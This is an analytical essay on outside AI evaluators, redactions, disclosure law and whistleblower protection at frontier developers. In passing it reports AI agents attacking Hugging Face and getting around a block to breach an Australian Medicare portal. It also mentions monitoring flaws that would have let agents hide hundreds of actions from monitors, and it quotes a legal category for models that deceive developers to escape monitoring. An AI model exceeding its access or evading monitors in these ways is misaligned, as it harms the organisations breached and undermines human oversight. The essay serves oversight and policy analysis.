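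Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies computing power, equipment and desks. This removes fees as a source of pressure, but the value of future access is still one. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, though the stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

### Interviews and internal messages

Employees can explain decisions that formal documents don't record. But at OpenAI, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo may interview people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them.

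Suppose five of a company's 500 technical staff know about a problem. An evaluator who interviews 40 people chosen at random has a 34% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 40, it can reduce that chance to zero. It may do so without meaning to, since managers tend to suggest the people who know the official procedures best. The five could contact the evaluator, but they would be less likely to if their employer would find out first.

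OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learned informally. The second rule is defensible because an engineer may repeat a rumour or misremember a date, and a published report that relied on the remark would be wrong. But an evaluator can check a fact without giving the company a say over whether it can be used. The evaluator could send the claim to the company, wait a fixed number of days for a correction, and publish the claim with any response.

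Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages are valuable evidence because people wrote them as events happened, often before they knew anyone would investigate. They might show that an engineer warned about unmonitored agents and nobody replied, which a manager could easily leave out of an interview. They still need careful interpretation. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

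The privacy objection is stronger for messages than for test results. Slack channels can contain personal matters, legal advice and plans for unrelated products, and staff might write less candidly if outsiders could read everything. A narrower right of access would avoid much of this. The evaluator could choose a safety decision and request all messages about it from the preceding two weeks, and someone outside the team that made the decision could run the search.

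Critics also compared the programme with Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, said that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz called the programme a retreat from the promise but welcomed it because OpenAI had let outside evaluators in voluntarily.

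OpenAI says that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Starting with limited access is reasonable for the most sensitive material, but it is harder to argue that broad access is unworkable when Anthropic, which also has rivals and trade secrets, gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk staff.

### What a refusal tells readers

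Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Suppose readers think a developer's records have a 20% chance of containing a serious problem. A developer with a problem refuses to give the evaluator the records 60% of the time, and a developer without one refuses 10% of the time for legitimate reasons. Out of 100 developers, 12 with a problem and 8 without one would refuse, so a reported refusal raises the chance of a problem to 12 / 20, or 60%. If the evaluator reports that the developer granted the request, the chance falls to 10%, before anyone considers what the records contained. If the contract forbids the evaluator from reporting how the developer responded, readers stay at 20%.

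A refusal is informative only if developers with a problem refuse much more often than those without one. If developers without a problem refused half of all requests in order to protect trade secrets, a refusal would raise the chance of a problem only from 20% to 23%. This is a further reason to define the grounds for refusal narrowly and in advance, because broad grounds let developers withhold more and make it harder for readers to draw any conclusion from a refusal.

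The right to report refusals may also prevent some of them. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) includes a model of a seller who can prove how good a product is or stay silent. Sellers of the best products show their proof, so buyers conclude that silent sellers have something worse. The best of the remaining sellers then gain by showing theirs, and this repeats until buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. The argument fails if buyers do not know that the seller has proof, or if showing it hurts the seller. Readers of an evaluator's list of refused requests learn that the evidence exists, which helps with the first problem. But showing the evidence could still expose trade secrets, so an AI developer's silence does not always mean the worst.

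Redactions differ from refusals because the evaluator has seen what the company removed. The evaluator can take the redacted evidence into account in its conclusion, and readers have to decide how far to trust its judgement. METR worked under three different sets of redaction terms during 2026.

| Work | What the developer could remove | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
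| Summer pilot at OpenAI, with Redwood Research | Sensitive information, from a summary that was already broad | Nothing on its own authority |
| Assessment of AI progress at Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic, announced in October | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether METR thought each redaction was justified |

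The summer pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Company staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI devices never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

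OpenAI learned from the pilot about weaknesses it had missed. The public learned much less, and readers of the summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a minor technical detail or a whole finding. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Transluce may not publish results from internal-only models, which are the models outsiders can least examine for themselves. This ban goes further than a redaction because it covers a whole class of evidence. Transluce will still send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but a regulator would learn of the unpublished results only if the committee or the company passed them on.

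### METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI progress at Anthropic is the best test so far of how much outsiders can learn from a heavily redacted report. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed staff and worked with data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that share.

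METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, but METR saw both versions and could make the discrepancy public. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, although it may have pleased investors as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

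Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no sign of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot examine its reasoning. METR wrote in its summary, which uncutnews.ch reproduces in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. METR listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

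Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that this work was separate from the new embedded programme. His roadmap argument is serious, because anyone with enough chips could use a method for speeding up research. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from rivals and the public. A second evaluator or a government agency could have checked METR's reading of it in confidence.

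Anthropic has not so far punished METR for criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and framing of an employee survey, among other things. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access later that year. This is only one case, and other evaluators might not fare as well, because METR's reputation makes it harder to drop than a lesser-known organisation.

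### How evaluators investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the two organizations published their report on 26 August. OpenAI and the researchers had planned two days on site, but because the data was incomplete, this became six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had done, and they received a more complete set only on the last visit.

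A fixed two-day visit would therefore have produced a report based on partial records. The researchers found the gap because they knew enough about such transcripts to notice that some were missing, and because they could come back. An agreement that lasts six weeks or four months allows some time for such follow-up, but the evaluator also needs a right to extend the work when important data arrives late. Otherwise a company could, deliberately or not, use up the time by delivering records slowly.

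OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. But they acknowledged that their decisions about what to write, edit and redact were influenced by a wish not to deter developers from inviting outside evaluators after the next serious incident.

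That concern is understandable, since OpenAI had no obligation to admit them. It also shows how dependence on access can affect a report without anyone making a threat. Readers can allow for a marked redaction, but they cannot tell whether an earlier draft used stronger words. The evaluator could address this simply by lodging its first complete draft with a regulator or an independent board before the company comments on it. Anyone with access to both versions could then see what had changed.

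### Attempts to set a standard

Evaluators face a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) puts it, partly because they have no uniform rules to rely on. Two groups tried to supply some in the autumn of 2026. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with five minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to:

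- use independent evaluators that have no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on their findings;
- admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree;
- allow publication, with time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons, and direct contact with the company's board;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding;
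- give them the access of highly privileged employees, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to meeting these conditions, though it denies METR access to model architecture, an exception the signatories did not propose. Anthropic's work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, fits the first condition poorly because Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. OpenAI has let in several organisations, and Transluce can take a complaint directly to the board committee. But Transluce's published terms include no time limit on redactions and no protection against retaliation, and they let OpenAI redact "other non-public information", which is much broader than the letter's list.

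On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement largely meets the last request, since Apollo may describe the restrictions placed on it. It falls short on private interviews, because OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can meet.

The Forum also publishes a longer standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It includes a checklist for evaluators to record the conditions they worked under, so readers can compare evaluations. The company being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its pilot at OpenAI, and METR has also used it.

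*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1 for requiring less disclosure of competing interests than medical and scientific journals do. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. One person who assessed Anthropic for METR was in talks about a job at Anthropic, and the correct answer to the checklist's question was still "No". METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have completed the checklist truthfully without mentioning such talks.

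Bak-Coleman also points out that the rule against control covers the company under evaluation but not its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work at OpenAI. He found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, an investor in one developer could gain from bad news about another, so an evaluator can have a motive to be too harsh as well as too lenient.

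The standard would be better if it listed more conflicts of interest, and medical journals show that such rules can fit on a page. But even with fuller disclosure, evaluators would still need the company to give them access to its next model, a problem Bak-Coleman acknowledges AEF-1 cannot address. Solving it would require a right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

### What bank examiners can teach

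Anthropic compares its programme with bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful because researchers have studied what happens to those examiners. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier AI laboratory, while large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades.

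After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), he found that they were too deferential to the banks. Staff also feared contradicting their superiors, whose push for consensus weakened the findings. One supervisor told Beim's team that within three weeks of starting the job he had seen capture, in which examiners come to share the bank's point of view.

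Beim relied on interviews at one institution and had no comparison group, so his report cannot show that working inside banks made examiners defer to them. Examiners who visited occasionally might have deferred too. But the report does show that access and legal authority were not enough to prevent deference. New York Fed examiners had far more power than METR or Apollo has, and many still hesitated to use it. Some of the pressure came from their own managers, which suggests that an evaluation organisation should let its embedded staff record their dissent when its leaders soften a conclusion.

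*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares federal and state examiners who assess the same banks. American law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule set in advance, which largely rules out the possibility that one group gets the worse banks. These examiners visit periodically and are not based at the bank, so the study is more about who employs the examiner than about the effects of being based there.

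Federal and state examiners applied the same rating system, but federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. State examiners then reversed part of the effect by upgrading banks more often. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that the federal examiners were seeing real weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped the banks would hire them. The difference had more to do with the weight state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with their resources.

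Even a perfect ban on job offers would not have removed the leniency, because examiners may go easy on a company out of concern for the people who depend on it. Embedded AI evaluators could be lenient for a similar reason if they share a developer's view that it is safer than its rivals. A second examiner from a different organisation can reveal this kind of leniency, but conflict-of-interest rules about money will not.

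OpenAI's programme makes such comparisons difficult because each of its four assessors has a different task. Suppose instead that Apollo and Transluce each judged the same 20 safety claims, and that Apollo found 4 unsupported while Transluce found 9. A regulator could first examine the claims on which they disagreed, though the totals would not show which evaluator was right. Repeating this over several rounds would show whether one evaluator was consistently more lenient. The two teams would need to work separately until both had finished, or they might settle on a shared view before anyone could compare their judgements.

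Bank examiners also have legal protections that embedded evaluators lack. A bank cannot refuse them entry or switch to another agency's examiners the next year because it disliked their examination. Since 2004, federal law has made senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they were responsible for. An AI developer can decide which evaluators to admit, and an evaluator can take a job with the developer whenever their contracts allow.

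Bank supervisors keep their ratings and most of their findings confidential, because they can order a bank to change its practices without telling anyone outside. METR, Apollo and Transluce cannot order a developer to do anything, so publication is their main source of influence. A redaction therefore does more harm in AI than in banking. If a developer redacts an embedded evaluator's evidence of a dangerous practice, officials who could stop the practice may never see it.

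## Disclosure duties and employees who report

A government can order a developer to report specified facts directly, instead of waiting for an evaluator to find evidence that the developer may then redact. It can also protect employees who report what the developer leaves out. California's SB 53 does both. The case for such laws depends on how much companies would disclose without them, and a well-known argument in economics implies that they would disclose almost everything.

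### When silence gives a company away

This is Paul Milgrom's argument from the previous section that buyers come to assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Sanford Grossman reached the same result in another 1981 paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Suppose companies' products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay more for safer products.

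If no company discloses its score, customers assume that each one scores the average, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by proving its score. Only companies between 0 and 50 stay silent, so customers assume that a silent company scores 25. Companies above 25 now gain by disclosing, which lowers that estimate to 12.5, and after seven rounds only companies below 1 are still silent. In this model, a regulator would need no disclosure law, because anyone could infer from a company's silence that its score was low.

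The process never starts if companies cannot prove their scores. If a company that scores 20 can claim 80 and nobody can check, every company will claim 80 and customers will learn nothing. A developer's own safety results are almost as hard to check. An auditor can therefore help a careful company prove its results.

Proof can also be expensive. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, studies managers who lose something by revealing what they know, for instance because competitors can use it. Suppose proving a score costs a company 10. A company that scores 20 is left with 10 if it discloses its score. If all the companies below 20 stay silent, customers value a silent company at 10 as well, so the company at 20 gains nothing by disclosing, and the process stops there with a fifth of companies silent. If proof costs 30, the process stops at 60, and customers can't tell a dangerous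 company from a fairly safe one that is protecting its methods.

Customers may also doubt whether a silent company has anything to reveal, as in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 75 of 100 companies have tested their products, and that the other 25 cannot prove they have no results. The untested companies would score 50 on average. If tested companies scoring below 33 also stay silent, they add 25 companies with an average score of about 17. Customers then value the whole silent group at its average, 33, so no tested company below 33 gains by disclosing its score. If 96 of the 100 companies had tested their products, the cutoff for staying silent would fall to 17. Requiring companies to test their products therefore makes silence more informative, even if the law doesn't require them to publish anything.

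Finally, the audience has to draw the right conclusion when a firm withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. That player earned more if the other guessed high, while the guesser earned more for being accurate. The informed players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Withholding often raised their earnings, because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback about the true number. People who read developers' safety reports seldom get such feedback, since they usually learn what a report left out only after something goes wrong.

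AI developers' record of voluntary disclosure fits these exceptions better than the original argument. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, scores what companies publish about their models on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers added companies and tougher indicators in 2025, so the fall does not show that each company published less. But if silence hurt companies, the lowest scorers should have felt strong pressure to catch up. The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true or the model is safe.

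### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

A regulator can also encourage companies to report their own violations by lowering the fine for those that do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose setting the lower fine at about what a company could expect to pay if it did not report. Suppose the fine for an unreported violation is 50 and the regulator finds a violation with probability 0.2. A company that does not report expects to pay 10, so a fine of 10 for reporting leaves it no worse off, and a fine of 9 gives it a reason to report.

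Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule. The regulator audits a random fifth of the companies that have not reported themselves, and an audit always finds a violation if there is one.

| | Same fine for everyone | Fine of 10 for companies that report |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the regulator learns of | 20 | 100 |
| Audits | 200 | 180 |
| Total fines | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The regulator does modestly fewer audits but learns of five times as many violations. Deterrence stays the same because a violator still expects to pay 10. As in the inspection game, the regulator has to keep auditing companies that report no violations, even though it finds nothing, because otherwise violators could stay silent without expecting a penalty.

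The official fine may be the smallest part of what a company loses by reporting a violation. Suppose publicity and lawsuits would cost it another 15 whenever a violation became known. Staying silent would then cost 0.2 × (50 + 15) = 13 on average, which is less than the 15 it would lose by reporting, so it would stay silent even if the regulator waived the fine for companies that report. The regulator can keep reports confidential, which reduces the losses from publicity and lawsuits, or find more violations. If it found 30% of them, staying silent would cost 19.5 on average, and a company would report if the fine for reported violations were below 4.5.

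The US Environmental Protection Agency's policy lets it waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days and fixes it. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule, since otherwise a company could pollute for years, disclose it and keep the savings.

SB 53 does not reduce fines for developers that report their own violations. It fines large developers that fail to report certain incidents. The incident need not be a violation, but a report might reveal that the developer broke its own safety framework, which is a violation. Suppose each violation brought the maximum fine of $1 million. A developer that reported the incident would pay $1 million for breaking its framework. One that didn't would pay $2 million if the state found out and nothing otherwise, so staying silent would cost less on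 average whenever the chance of discovery was below one half. Lower fines for developers that report promptly would correct this.

### Three sets of rules for AI developers

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most duties on those with revenue above $500 million, according to the unofficial copy of its full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois has followed with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit.

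The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act binds companies either way, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The table's details of the New York law come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
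|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Safety framework; a report with each new model, summarising risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The same, but the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail" | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports; summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | The same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
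| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | 2 to 15 days from learning of the incident, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Internal deployment | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summaries every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts | Covers development before release, but the act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market |
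| False statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to official requests |

The three maximum fines differ widely for a large company. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would risk $1 million in California, or 0.005% of its revenue, and $600 million in the EU. If a false claim about safety helped it win a $50 million contract, California's fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out. Both American laws also excuse a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That is fair to companies that make honest mistakes about a poorly understood technology, but it makes deliberate falsehoods harder to prove.

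California and New York require a developer to publish its report when it makes a model available to others. Neither law counts internal use as deployment, so the public may learn nothing about a model that the company has used for months. The state receives a summary of the company's own risk assessment, but neither law requires the company to include the underlying test results. Officials therefore have to take the summary largely on trust unless they can obtain the records another way.

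Each state lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. A court or an authorised official could check the redactions later, but neither law appoints anyone to compare the two versions routinely.

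### Which incidents count

A deadline applies only to events that the law defines as incidents. California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
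- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Only SB 53's item on deception could plausibly have covered it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing an earlier, broader bill.

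A high threshold spares officials from searching thousands of trivial reports, on every blocked command and failed test, for the few that matter. But near misses are often the best warning of worse to come, and under the current definition the state might receive no report until a model had injured someone. A middle course would require developers to report promptly whenever a model gets into another organisation's systems without permission, and to submit a quarterly count of lesser events.

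After the attack, OpenAI similarly called on California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). New York may not need a new law, since the RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements. The office could not easily lower the act's threshold, but it could ask for information about other events.

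*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

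### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the block. The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the following sequence.

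| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
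| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies learn of it | 92 |

The Australian government made the breach public on 24 September. The harm seems to have been small, though nobody in Australia could have known that in July. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but that the agent did see aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

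OpenAI took at least four weeks to notify Australia after recording the breach. If the breach had been a reportable incident and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, SB 53 would have required a report by 27 August and the RAISE Act by about 15 August. But the breach would probably have fallen below the threshold of both laws, for the same reasons as the Hugging Face attack. Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law lists only American public bodies as recipients with whom the office may share it. A rule requiring developers to notify the victim would have been more useful to Australia than either state law.

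OpenAI may have had reasons for some of the delay. It found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access connected with its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Confirming what happened at each one takes time. But a developer could send a short warning within days and correct it later, since both state laws let developers amend their reports.

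The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, and no reporting deadline would have shortened it, because such deadlines run only from discovery. A developer that monitors its agents poorly can comply with a 72-hour rule and still report an incident months after it happened. The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed would address this if someone checks whether the monitoring works.

The Australian government added nine days to the delay. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Officials then spent several days confirming the vulnerability before they told ministers' offices. The government had also failed to detect the breach itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Disclosure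 laws therefore also need an agency that reads reports when they arrive and knows whom to contact.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Employees often know about a problem long before the company reports it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than the commission did.

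The study includes only frauds that came to light, so it can't show what share of all frauds employees miss or conceal. It does suggest that a regulator who relied on auditors alone would miss many problems that insiders could reveal. An employee may have witnessed a decision that an auditor wouldn't know to ask about.

In 82% of the cases in which a whistleblowing employee's name became known, the employee was fired, resigned under pressure or ended up with very different duties. Financial rewards seem to have helped offset this risk. In health care, where the government is a major customer, a federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in others, though health care may also differ in other ways. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

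SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward beyond possible payment of their legal fees. Even if it gave them 30% of any fine, they would receive at most $300,000 per violation. That may not persuade a highly paid researcher to risk a career in an industry with few employers, and larger rewards would require larger fines.

Fear of retaliation matters most when few people know about a problem. Suppose ten employees know that their company has misreported a test, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells them is 40%. If the company then dismisses a colleague for talking to outsiders and each employee's chance falls to 2%, the chance that at least one tells them drops to 18%. The company also has less reason to report itself, because the regulator is less likely to find out.

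### Whom the law protects

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report anything they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that forbids it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

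The burden of proof favours the employee, who has to show that the protected report was probably one factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This is sensible because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

Whistleblower laws protect only some workers, and only when they report to certain recipients. In California, engineers outside safety work have only the state's general whistleblower law to protect them. SB 53 does not cover contractors or, because they work for another organisation, embedded evaluators. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general employment law.

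The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more people, covering contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. They can report directly to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities do not act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to reports of AI Act violations, for which the European AI Office opened a confidential online channel in November 2025. However, the protection works through member states' employment law, so it would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

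| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the most serious risks | Staff, former staff, contractors, job applicants |
| Protected recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues with authority to investigate | The employer, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
| Who must explain a dismissal | The company, once the employee shows that the report was a factor | The company, once the employee shows that a report preceded the harm |

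Neither list of recipients includes outside evaluators. An employee who gives METR confidential information about a dangerous model may therefore have no clear legal protection, even if the disclosure helps with oversight that the developer has promised.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

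Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the message to the remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

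OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Referring to the letter the three had published, they described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they agreed with the letter's call to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The company did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

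Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks trade secrets, and privacy is a legitimate reason not to discuss the details. But a company without good evidence would also benefit from staying silent, so outsiders can infer little from the silence.

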